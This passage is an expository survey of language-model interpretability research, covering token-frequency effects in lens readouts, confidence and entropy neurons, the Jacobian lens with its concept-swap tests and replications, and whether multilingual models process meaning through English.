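| Small | 0.78 | 0.14 / 0.83 | 19.4 / 65.9 |
| Medium | 0.43 | 0.14 / 0.34 | 14.6 / 21.3 |
| Large | 0.61 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 12.7 / 13.6 |
| XL | 0.70 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 11.4 / 12.1 |

(The third column gives the KL divergence between the model's average output and the word frequencies of its training text.)

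In the smallest model, removing $\beta$ made common tokens much less likely and rare ones more likely. In the two largest, removing it changed little, so these models must handle frequency mostly in other ways. The high correlation for GPT-2 XL doesn't contradict this, because it depends on the order of the contributions, not their size.

The logit lens and the tuned lens both add the same $\beta$ pattern to the readout at every layer of GPT-2. This is a clear vocabulary effect, but it can't explain the common tokens in Gupta and colleagues' early readouts, because Llama models show the same trend and their RMSNorm has no such offset. The logit lens also includes $\beta$ in GPT-2 and Pythia, yet its early readouts were mostly rarer tokens.

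Kobayashi and colleagues also found that the final hidden vectors of BERT-base are almost perpendicular to $\beta$ before the model adds it. The average absolute cosine was 0.08, compared with about 0.03 for random directions in 768 dimensions. They conclude that the frequency adjustment is not present in the hidden vectors before this step. If the same were true of GPT-2 and Pythia, there would be no early frequency guess for later layers to refine. But BERT, unlike GPT-2 and Pythia, fills in masked words, and its hidden vectors could still encode frequency along a direction other than $\beta$.

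### Neurons that adjust confidence

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found individual neurons in the last MLP that shift predictions towards or away from word frequencies. (A neuron is one entry of the vector inside an MLP, and it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.) If $f(v)$ is a token's frequency, adding $\alpha\log f(v)$ to every logit changes the probabilities to

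$$p'(v)\propto p(v)\,f(v)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, a token that is 100 times as common as another gains a factor of $100^{0.1}\approx1.58$ relative to it.

Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time in Pythia-410M at its average activation and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the measurement while holding constant the logits' component along the log-frequency pattern. For some neurons, this removed much of the effect on the loss. They call these "token frequency neurons" and also found them in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B.

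One of these neurons brings the output closer to actual word frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This suggests that the model would otherwise predict common tokens more often than they occur. The neuron's measured effect is to make the model less confident, but someone who read it through the unembedding matrix would see mostly rare tokens and might take it for a detector of unusual words.

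Entropy neurons also lower the model's confidence, but their effect barely appears in a token list because they write long vectors along directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. In GPT-2 small, roughly the last dozen of the matrix's 768 singular values are close to zero, and entropy neurons write almost entirely along the corresponding directions. This makes the hidden vector longer with almost no direct effect on the logits. The final normalization then divides by a larger number, which shrinks every logit.

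The three logits in the first toy example were 2.5 for " sister", 2 for " aunt" and 3 for " the". If an entropy neuron doubled the divisor, they would become 1.25, 1 and 1.5. The ranking would stay the same, but the probability of " the" would fall from 50.6% to 41.9%.

GPT-2 adds $\beta$ after this division, so the offset doesn't shrink. As the rest of the vector gets smaller, the output moves towards the distribution that $\beta$ alone would give, which in GPT-2 small broadly follows word frequency. The two mechanisms together should therefore make the model rely more on common words when it is uncertain. Llama models have no offset, so shrinking the logits moves their output towards equal probabilities instead.

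Rescaling by the normalization accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2, Llama2-7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism by retraining GPT-2 models to work with a fixed divisor. Fixing any of the three strongest entropy neurons at its average activation increased the loss in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the retrained version. The retrained model was also more confident, although the researchers suspect that losing these neurons' effect was not the only reason.

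Later studies looked for neurons that especially affect rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) found that a small group of neurons with a strong influence on rare tokens emerges as Pythia models train, with some raising those tokens' probabilities and others lowering them. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) studied the same question but excluded the rarest tokens, which behaved inconsistently. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), work on Pythia and GPT-2 shows that such neurons act together but are scattered through the network, with no separate module for rare words.

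*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) studies a single direction in the normalized final hidden vector that represents how often words occur, regardless of context. Measuring earlier hidden vectors along this direction could test whether early predictions are based on word frequency. This would not require training a lens, but it would work only if the direction has the same meaning in those layers.

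## The Jacobian lens and the test for hidden reasoning steps

A language model might complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" by first identifying a spider and then recalling how many legs spiders have. Or it might produce "8" directly, because "8" often appears near "legs" and "webs" in text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used the Jacobian lens to look for unspoken steps such as "spider", then edited those steps to see whether the answer changed.

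### From a small change to a list of tokens

The Jacobian lens measures how the final vectors respond when an earlier vector changes slightly. A Jacobian is a matrix of these responses. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which entry $i$ of the final vector changes with entry $j$ of the earlier one.

A change at position $t$ can affect the final vector at that position and at every later position $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians over these pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, which gave one matrix per layer:

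$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The lens multiplies a hidden vector by this matrix and then applies the model's own last steps, so the logit of token $v$ is

$$u_v\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. In the earlier example where the later layers rotate every vector a quarter turn, the Jacobian is that same rotation in every text, so the Jacobian lens corrects the mismatch that made the logit lens's readouts wrong. If the later layers also added a constant vector, the Jacobian would not include it, because adding a constant doesn't affect how the output changes with the input. The Jacobian lens therefore has no learned constant that could fill early readouts with common words, although it still applies any offset in the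 model's final normalization.

The lens is also less likely than the tuned lens to skip ahead to the answer. Let $m$ be the amount of "Mars" in the hidden vector, and suppose a neuron that promotes " red" has output $\max(0, m-1)$, so it turns on only when $m$ exceeds 1. In most texts $m$ is 0, and a tiny increase leaves the neuron off. If $m$ exceeds 1 only in the one text in 1,000 that is about Mars, the neuron's output rises on average by only 0.001 times the increase in $m$, so the lens barely connects the Mars direction with " red". Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a similar explanation in a review invited by Anthropic and published in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

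Averaging also limits what the lens can find. If a direction raises a token's score in half of all texts and lowers it equally in the other half, the effects cancel. Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens favours "coherent" directions, along which small changes grow strongly and consistently. When they varied a feature's coherence in two small systems trained or designed to predict sequences, the lens's response changed as predicted. The lens may therefore miss a concept that the model uses differently across contexts.

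In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe the readout as an average over expected future outputs, in which a few concepts and the near future dominate. A word's appearance in the readout alone therefore can't show that the model reasons with that word.

### One direction for each token

Apart from the rescaling in the normalization, a token's score is the dot product of the hidden vector with a fixed direction,

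$$j_v=J_\ell^{\top}u_v.$$

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that a token's lens vector is the direction in which a small change raises the token's score fastest, on average across contexts. The calculation first folds the normalization's learned scale into the token's unembedding row to avoid ambiguity between the two.

Each lens vector is a token's output vector translated into the coordinates of an earlier layer. The translation can change lengths and angles, but it preserves every linear relation. For example, if the output vector for " Paris" equals the one for " France" plus some vector $d$, the lens vector for " Paris" equals the one for " France" plus $J_\ell^\top d$. The Jacobian lens therefore corrects for coordinate changes between layers, but it doesn't remove structure that comes from the vocabulary.

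Many combinations of lens vectors can produce the same hidden vector, so Gurnee and colleagues chose a sparse one. They approximated the hidden vector with positive amounts of a few lens vectors, usually at most 25. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the hidden vectors.

### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

To replace one concept with another, Gurnee and colleagues split the hidden vector into an amount of each token's lens vector and a remainder $r$ that is perpendicular to both. They then exchange the two amounts:

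$$h=c_a j_a+c_b j_b+r\quad\longrightarrow\quad h'=c_b j_a+c_a j_b+r.$$

For example, suppose the lens vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "spider" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant", and the hidden vector is (3.3, 0.4, 4). The hidden vector is 3 times the spider vector plus 0.5 times the ant vector plus the remainder (0, 0, 4). Exchanging the two coefficients gives 0.5 times the spider vector plus 3 times the ant vector plus the same remainder, which equals (2.3, 2.4, 4).

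Before the swap, the dot products with the two lens vectors are 3.3 and 2.3, so a readout would show "ant" as a close second. Most of the "ant" score comes from the overlap between the two lens vectors. Solving for both coordinates together removes the effect of this overlap, so the coordinates (3 and 0.5) differ much more than the scores.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens returned "spider" at intermediate layers of the web-spinning prompt, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" at every position changed the model's top answer from "8" to "6".

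Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 prompts that required an unspoken intermediate fact, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. After the swap, the model's top choice was the answer matching the replacement in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps using directions from the logit lens and tuned lens succeeded substantially less often. These results show that translating directions into the coordinates of earlier layers matters, but they don't show that the model reasons in two steps, because the method selects directions for their effect on outputs.

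### Does the swap smuggle in the answer?

A swap could succeed because the intermediate's vector already contains some of the answer. Nanda illustrates this with a prompt that asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. Suppose each output vector is the sum of a part for the nation and a part for the type of word:

$$u_{\text{France}}=f+n,\quad u_{\text{Paris}}=f+k,\quad u_{\text{China}}=g+n,\quad u_{\text{Beijing}}=g+k.$$

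The model could then get $f$ from " champagne" and $k$ from "capital city" at the same time, and add them to produce " Paris". It would never have to identify France first. In this case, the difference between " France" and " China" is $f-g$, and so is the difference between " Paris" and " Beijing". The lens vectors inherit the relation:

$$j_{\text{France}}-j_{\text{China}}=j_{\text{Paris}}-j_{\text{Beijing}}.$$

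The consequence is exact if the two lens vectors in each pair have the same length. Swapping their coordinates then reflects the hidden vector along their difference $d$:

$$h'=h-2\,\frac{h\cdot d}{d\cdot d}\,d.$$

Swaps in this formula differ only in $d$. If replacing France with China has the same $d$ as replacing Paris with Beijing, the two swaps are the same edit and have the same effect at every layer. A successful country swap would then be no evidence that the model had worked out the country before the capital.

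A weaker version of the objection is that the vectors for " France" and " Paris" are only similar, so editing one partly edits the other. The spider vector might likewise overlap slightly with the vector for "8".

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping the intermediate step works only because the swap also introduces the answer. If so, swapping the intermediate and swapping the answer directly should take effect at the same depth. They applied each swap at different ranges of layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth.

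This result rules out the exact version of the objection as a general explanation, because identical edits would work at the same depths. Nanda concludes that it also rules out similarity alone between the two vectors as an explanation. If the intermediate vector were only a diluted copy of the answer vector, swapping the answer should work at least as well in the same layers.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the effects only in trials where the swap succeeded, so the comparison doesn't explain the other 30%. The answer swap also depends on the answer already being present along its lens vector. If the model had computed the answer early but stored it in another form, swapping the lens coordinates would do little, and the model would appear to have computed the answer later than it did. The shared part $f$ could also contribute to some successful swaps without explaining all of them.

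A multi-step sum provides separate evidence about the order of the steps. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the lens's top-ranked number was 21 at about 71% of the way through Opus 4.5, 42 about 8% later and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Any similarity between the numbers' output vectors wouldn't by itself put them in the order of the calculation. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the order by patching activations. Nanda gives weight to a further check, in which vectors computed from average differences in activations, without the lens, identified the same layers.

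Outside Anthropic's models, comparing swaps of the intermediate with swaps of the answer has not favoured the two-step explanation. When Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia made this comparison on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included linearly related pairs such as France and Paris. If so, the vocabulary objection could still plausibly explain the Qwen result, even though the timing test counts against it for Sonnet 4.5.

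### Splitting a concept into two parts

The swaps described so far use directions built from the unembedding matrix. Gurnee and colleagues also built a vector for each intermediate without using the lens. For China, they used prompts that implied the country through different clues and asked different questions about it. They averaged the hidden vectors from these prompts, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. Varying the questions should stop any single answer, such as " Beijing", from dominating the vector.

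They then split this vector into a J-space part made from 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10–15% of the vector's variance. Across 90 prompts, they swapped concepts along each part:

| Direction of the swap | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors of the two tokens | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged vector | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

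In the last row, they held the coordinates at their values from the unedited run. This stopped later layers from converting the remainder back into the J-space form of the concept, and most of the remainder's effect disappeared.

The experiment makes it unlikely that the raw swaps worked only because of a quirk in how the lens represents individual tokens. It also shows that the small token-related part affects these answers far more than its share of the variance would suggest. However, the comparison partly favours that part by design, because lens vectors are directions that change token scores, whereas much of the remainder could represent grammar, position or other properties that don't affect the answer to a factual question.

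The 6% result also depends on which coordinates Gurnee and colleagues held fixed. They fixed those of the tokens in the concept's J-space part and of the token naming the concept. If the tokens fixed for China included " Beijing", this would directly block one of the possible answers. Repeating the test without fixing the coordinates of answer tokens would show whether the remainder has to pass through the intermediate concept.

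### What the method guarantees

Some link between the lens and the model's output follows from how the lens is defined. A token's lens vector is the direction that most raises that token's score, so adding enough of it should make the model more likely to say the token. When Sonnet 4.5 had silently chosen a sport, the lens showed "Soccer", and swapping this for "Rugby" made the model say "Rugby". This confirms that the averaged Jacobian is accurate enough to work on a new prompt, but it isn't strong evidence of hidden reasoning.

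Stronger evidence comes from swaps that do more than make the model say the new word. In separate prompts about France, swapping in "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the main language and the continent. Promoting only the word " China" would not produce three different answers that are all correct for China. But shared parts of the output vectors could still help produce them, since the question already sets the type of answer and the swap only has to supply the nation.

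Other examples are harder to explain through such relations. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 planned to end the next line with "fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" in its hidden vectors also changed an earlier word, turning "the coming fight" into "the morning light". In another prompt, the model had to decide whether to repeat a previous choice, A, or switch to B. Swapping the tokens for repeating and switching reversed its decision in both directions. Nanda found no good alternative explanation for this result. The lens showed the chosen strategy at the full stop ending the user's message, and Nanda saw no good reason for the model to represent it there if it were only predicting the next token.

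Gurnee and colleagues also found swaps that affected one task but not another. After Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, they swapped Spanish for French. The model then named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. If the swap had simply made French words more likely, the continuation should have changed too. However, they edited only the positions in the question, so the model could still read the language from the passage.

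A broader test removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, except those for tokens among the model's ten most likely next words. The heaviest version of this edit reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge and sentiment tests hardly changed. Accuracy on maths problems fell less when the model could write out its working. Because the edit spared the likely next words, it can't have lowered accuracy on two-step questions simply by deleting the answer the model was about to give.

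### Missing words and weak results for numbers

The basic lens can output only single tokens, so it showed "black" when Sonnet 4.5 considered blackmail, and "phot" for photosynthesis. Barez and colleagues point out that a readout of "photo" could stand for photoperiodism (how organisms respond to day length) or many other words.

Nanda's team found that a vocabulary can also make a concept visible. Qwen's tokenizer has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including 什么意思 ("what meaning"). Four such tokens appeared after puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise a pun, although removing them had little effect. A model without such tokens might represent the same kind of uncertainty, but this lens could not show it as a single token.

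The template lens was Gurnee and colleagues' attempt to remove this limit. They asked Claude to write passages that would naturally continue with a given word, and averaged the hidden vectors $\mu_w$ just before that word. The word's direction is then

$$t_w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the hidden vectors over all the passages, and the small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable. This works for words of any length. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed a composer's nationality from Russian to German, which was impossible using the lens vectors for the first fragments of their names.

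The template lens never multiplies by the unembedding matrix, yet it performed about as well as the Jacobian lens on the 50 two-step questions with single-token intermediates. This is good evidence that those results don't depend on the exact geometry of the matrix's rows. The template lens still depends partly on the vocabulary, because training pushes the vectors just before a word towards that word's output vector. It also sometimes returned the answer instead of the intermediate step. A few words ranked at the top for many unrelated texts, and the team filtered them out.

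Results for number words were weak even though many of them are single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues tested swaps of countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. Swaps of countries worked best. Across all categories, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when they doubled the strength.

A concept was usually easier to swap if its lens vector was close to the hidden vector before the edit, and number words were the furthest away. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that differ from the vectors for " three" or " seven". Number tokens do sometimes appear in the readout, as in the arithmetic example, so the failure doesn't apply to every kind of number or task.

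### What happened in other models

Nanda's team built its Qwen lens from only 25 texts. That is probably enough, since in Sonnet 4.5 a Jacobian lens built from as few as 10 texts beat both other lenses at finding intermediate concepts. The results for misspelled words and prompts in other languages replicated, but those for poetry and arithmetic did not. Nanda thinks experimental error or Qwen's weaker abilities could plausibly explain the failures.

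In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda concludes that the Jacobian lens clearly finds something significant, but that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after seeing the results. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and return some false ones, and so recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. According to the review, most of the lens's advantage over the logit lens likely comes from including later positions, because versions that measured effects only at the current position were just slightly better than the logit lens.

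*JLence*, an independent reproduction on four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, had more mixed results. On a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the Jacobian lens ranked " Paris" highly many layers before the logit lens did. But this is a poor test of two-step reasoning, because a model can get the answer by associating the Eiffel Tower with Paris, without identifying France.

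The reproduction also tested whether swapping France for China changed answers about Germany. It didn't in Qwen2.5-7B, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B the probability of " Berlin" as Germany's capital fell from 48% to 0.8%. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the edited model answered " Beijing" with a probability of 72% for Germany, compared with 42% for France. The reflection formula suggests that if the lens vectors for France and Germany are similar, a hidden vector representing Germany also points along the difference between France and China, so the swap moves it towards China as well. In the two affected models, then, some of the effect attributed to "France" belongs to a direction shared by European countries.

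The reproduction found no selective effects at any size it tested. Swapping Spanish for French changed the continuation as well as the named language. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the main J-space directions reduced multi-step reasoning performance by 35.6%, but removing the same number of random directions reduced it by 31.8%. This ablation was not an exact replication, because it used a fixed set of directions, whereas Gurnee and colleagues chose different ones at each position. The result still shows why a drop in accuracy needs to be compared with the drop from removing random directions.

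Models also differ in whether a concept appears only when a task needs it. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examined Ouro-2.6B, which passes its hidden vectors through the same layers repeatedly. The name of a passage's language was easier to read from those vectors when the question required it, but this difference disappeared in a version fine-tuned for reasoning.

### The failed test on GPT-2

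A self-described beginner compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium, using 60 test prompts to measure how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token at each layer. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer, it did better by one rank (220 versus 221).

The first lens used only 30 sequences, but refitting it on 150 left the result almost unchanged. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each sequence improved the average rank in early layers from about 8,300 to 1,900, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 400. The Jacobian lens still lost at every layer of the small model.

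Next-token prediction may be the wrong test for the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that it predicted the next token worse than both other lenses through most of Sonnet 4.5, although it was the best at finding intermediate concepts. A fairer test on GPT-2 would use questions that it can answer and that have a known intermediate step. In the other reproduction, the logit lens also matched or beat the Jacobian lens on next-token agreement in the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the Jacobian lens did better in the 7B model.

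The GPT-2 comparison also included the next five tokens of the text. The Jacobian lens might have done better here because it averages over later positions, but at layer 9 of the small model it gave those tokens probabilities several thousand times lower than the logit lens did. This is more troubling than the next-token result, though it still doesn't test the main claim, because an intermediate step such as "spider" need not appear in the text.

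Word frequency affected both lenses. GPT-2's final offset adds the same logits on every prompt, and these correlated with log token frequency at 0.656, similar to what Kobayashi and colleagues found. When the beginner subtracted this offset, the correct token's rank at the first layer tested worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. Much of the apparent accuracy in early layers therefore came from favouring common tokens. But both lenses add the same offset, so it doesn't explain why one beat the other.

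A good rank can be misleading. When the beginner kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the averaged Jacobian, the lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers, but it scored better by returning common tokens regardless of the prompt. Across all 60 prompts, it returned only nine different top tokens, all generic ones such as commas and spaces.

### Reading the early layers

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the lens vectors lie in a small part of the available space and the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether those layers lack concepts that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to find them.

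*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports evidence that the Jacobian lens is partly responsible. The R-lens uses the same averaging but changes how derivatives pass back through the network. For instance, it treats the normalization's divisor as a constant, which should reduce the build-up of errors over many layers. It recovered more intermediates than the Jacobian lens in the larger models tested, but not in the smallest ones. When a prompt asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens returned "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, while the Jacobian lens did so only by layer 14.

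But an early "Japan" may not be a reasoning step. "Sushi" and "Japan" often appear together in text, and GPT-2's matrices associate " Alice" with " Wonderland" before any layer has run. To check whether the directions matter, the researchers removed the direction for each intermediate answer on 30 two-step questions. Removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens direction in nearly all the models. But they made this edit near the end of the prompt, not at words such as "sushi", so the result doesn't show that the models used the earliest readouts.

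The researchers have released matched lenses for eight open models in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*. Others could use them, with questions hard enough to require two steps, to test again whether the intermediate appears before the answer. The earlier test in Qwen did not find that the intermediate appeared first.

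## Do multilingual models work through English?

Meta trained its Llama 2 models, released in 2023, on text that was 89.70% English and only 0.13% Chinese. The models can still translate French words into Chinese, but when researchers apply the logit lens to intermediate layers during such a translation, the top token is often an English word. A popular interpretation is that the models think in English.

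The result comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). One of its prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" with the translation left blank. Llama 2 answers "花", but its middle layers decode to "flower".

To make the readouts easy to score, they used only Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. They found 139 such words and built 353 prompts that asked for translations from German, French or Russian into Chinese. The largest model, which has 80 layers, went through three phases:

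| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Leading answer | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | Neither | About 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese | Rises to 30% |

Entropy measures how widely the readout spreads probability across tokens. A value of 14 bits corresponds to about 16,000 equally likely tokens out of 32,000, and 1–2 bits to two to four tokens. Token energy measures how closely the hidden vector aligns with the rows of the unembedding matrix, relative to how closely those rows align with one another.

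The two smaller Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B behaved similarly. English also led in the middle layers when the models filled a gap in a sentence, and when the target language was German, French or Russian.

At least three explanations fit these readouts. The model may turn "fleur" into an English word and then translate that word into Chinese. It may represent the idea of a flower in a form that all its languages share but that lies nearer to the output vectors of English words. Or the hidden vector may have no bias toward any language, and the lens returns English because of how the unembedding matrix is built.

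Wendler and colleagues favor the explanation that the model works in concepts shared across languages, and that these concepts lie closer to English than to other languages. They point to the low token energy in the middle layers, which means that most of the hidden vector has little effect on the readout. This fits their view, but it doesn't show what that part of the vector represents.

### Row length and single tokens

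Neel Nanda suspects that English tokens have slightly longer unembedding rows because they are more common. Tokens with longer rows reach the top of a readout more often, as the earlier row-length calculation showed.

The unembedding rows in Llama 2's largest model have an average length of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.23. Suppose the row for "flower" is one standard deviation longer than average and the row for "花" is one standard deviation shorter. The normalized hidden vector has a length of about 90, ignoring the learned scale. If it has a cosine of 0.1 with both rows, the logits are 90 × 1.75 × 0.1 = 15.8 and 90 × 1.29 × 0.1 = 11.6. The logit lens would then make "flower" about 63 times as likely as "花", although the hidden vector's direction is equally close to both rows.

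Row length could therefore determine which of the two translations ranks higher. But it can't explain why the lens returns "flower" rather than another English word. Longer English rows would favor "river" and "table" just as much, so the hidden vector must already encode the meaning.

It is also unclear whether English rows are longer. In models trained with Adam, common tokens often have shorter embeddings than rare ones, which is the opposite of what Nanda's suggestion requires. Repeating the experiment with all rows scaled to the same length would show how much row length matters.

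A shortage of single-token words is a weaker explanation, because every Chinese word in the main test was a single token and English still led. Wendler and colleagues do suspect that tokenization affects a simpler task, in which the model only repeats a word. In that task, Chinese rose alongside English, but English rose first in German, French and Russian, where only 13–55% of the words were single tokens. However, Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers of the repetition task, even though only one of its 99 words was a single token.

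The scoring makes such comparisons uncertain. For a word that may span several tokens, it sums the probabilities of every token that could begin the word, including single letters, so an unrelated word that starts with the same letter can add to the total.

### A language-neutral vector can look English

The output vectors of a word and its translation may share a component for meaning and differ mainly in a component for language. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, found evidence of this in three models. They subtracted the output vectors of translated words from each other, using eight European languages. For most language pairs, these differences pointed partly in a common direction, while differences between random words did not. The pattern was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish. The study did not include Chinese.

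This structure could produce Wendler and colleagues' result even if the model does not use English internally. Suppose the first entry of each vector represents meaning and the second represents language. The output vectors are (2, 0.5) for "flower" and (1.5, −1) for "花". A hidden vector of (3, 0) has no language component, but its logits are 6 for "flower" and 4.5 for "花", so between these two words the lens assigns "flower" a probability of 82%. If a later layer adds (0, −2) to select Chinese, the logits become 5 and 6.5, and "花" has a probability of 82%.

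The English token initially scores higher only because its row in the unembedding matrix has a larger entry for the meaning. Training could cause this, since "flower" appears far more often than "花" in the training data. Northeastern's *Week 1*, a page from an interpretability course, likewise suggests that a matrix trained mostly on English may project any vector more readily onto English tokens.

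In this example, we can say equally well that the concept lies nearer to English or that the lens is biased toward English, because both describe the same dot product. Distinguishing between them requires evidence that doesn't depend on the unembedding matrix.

### Moving the concept without the language

Activation patching provides such evidence because it tests how changing the running model affects its actual output. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B one prompt asking for the Italian word for "book" and another asking for the Chinese word for "lemon". They copied the hidden vector at the end of the Italian prompt into the Chinese one, at a single layer each time.

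Copying it before layer 12 did not change the model's answer, the Chinese word for "lemon". Copying it between about layers 12 and 16 made the model answer "limone", the Italian word for "lemon", and copying it at later layers made the model answer "libro", the Italian word for "book". The output language therefore reaches the final position before the concept does, and the model can combine one prompt's language with the other's concept.

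In another experiment, the researchers averaged the hidden vectors for a concept over prompts with words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Replacing the French word's vector in a French-to-Chinese prompt with this average raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not help, so the gain probably came from combining languages. The researchers found the same improvement in six other models.

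This is good evidence that the languages share a representation of the concept, because averaging five separate representations should have worked poorly. But the model could still be working through English. If it had converted all five words into an internal version of the English "book", their average would also work well.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, do report an English stage. They wrote prompts that asked for the same sentence in different languages, then copied the hidden vector at the end of a prompt asking for English into one asking for another language. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the output began switching to English at around layer 16, whether the copied vector came from a prompt for the same sentence or an unrelated one. The content of the sentence began to transfer at layer 17, and most switches to other languages began only at layers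 22 to 24. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order, though less sharply in Llama. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the models start from a default English signal.

One of their controls makes this doubtful. They added the average difference between the English prompts' vectors and the other prompts' vectors, instead of copying a whole vector. If all the prompts held the same English default at layer 16, that default would cancel in the subtraction and the addition would do nothing. But the addition switched the output to English about as well as copying did, so by that layer the model already distinguishes a request for English from other requests. English does seem special, because the model can switch to it earlier, but this doesn't show that every translation passes through it.

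### Models trained on less English

If training produces the preference for English, a different mix of languages should change it. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models of the same size. When the output was Japanese, English was the leading language in the middle-layer readouts of Llama 2, whose training text was only 0.10% Japanese. Swallow, a version of Llama 2 trained further on mostly Japanese text, showed both languages. In LLM-jp, trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese, English almost disappeared from the readouts on two of the three tasks.

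These differences between models could still come from the lens, because each unembedding matrix was trained on the same text as the rest of its model. A comparison within LLM-jp is more useful because the matrix stays the same. The model's middle layers favoured English when the output was French, but Japanese when the output was Chinese. A fixed bias toward one language in the matrix would not produce this pattern, so the hidden vectors must differ in a way that affects which language the lens reads out.

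Shared characters may explain part of the difference, though. The researchers chose Japanese and Chinese words that are written differently, but their example pair, 原則 and 原则, has the same first character, so a hidden vector that gives the Chinese word a high score would also raise the score of the Japanese one.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, studied multilingual representations without vocabulary readouts. They trained small models on five languages, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text, and one model on French, German, Arabic and Chinese alone. All the models used tokenizers trained on balanced text. The team broke the models' MLP outputs into features and measured how evenly each feature was active across languages. In the 12-layer models, including the one trained without English, middle-layer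 features were the most multilingual.

Shared representations can therefore develop without English. However, the measure gives more weight to features that are active more often, so features for punctuation or sentence structure could account for some of the sharing. A small model trained without English also can't show whether a large model trained mostly on English is biased towards English.

### English steering vectors

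Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make the strongest case that multilingual models work through English. They had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. In the Mandarin sentences, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages.

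In Llama and Aya, this happened often for nouns and verbs but seldom for articles and prepositions. If the lens just favoured common English tokens, "the" and "of" should have been among the words it showed most often. The pattern fits a shared representation of meaning better, although it may also arise because many grammatical words lack an exact English equivalent.

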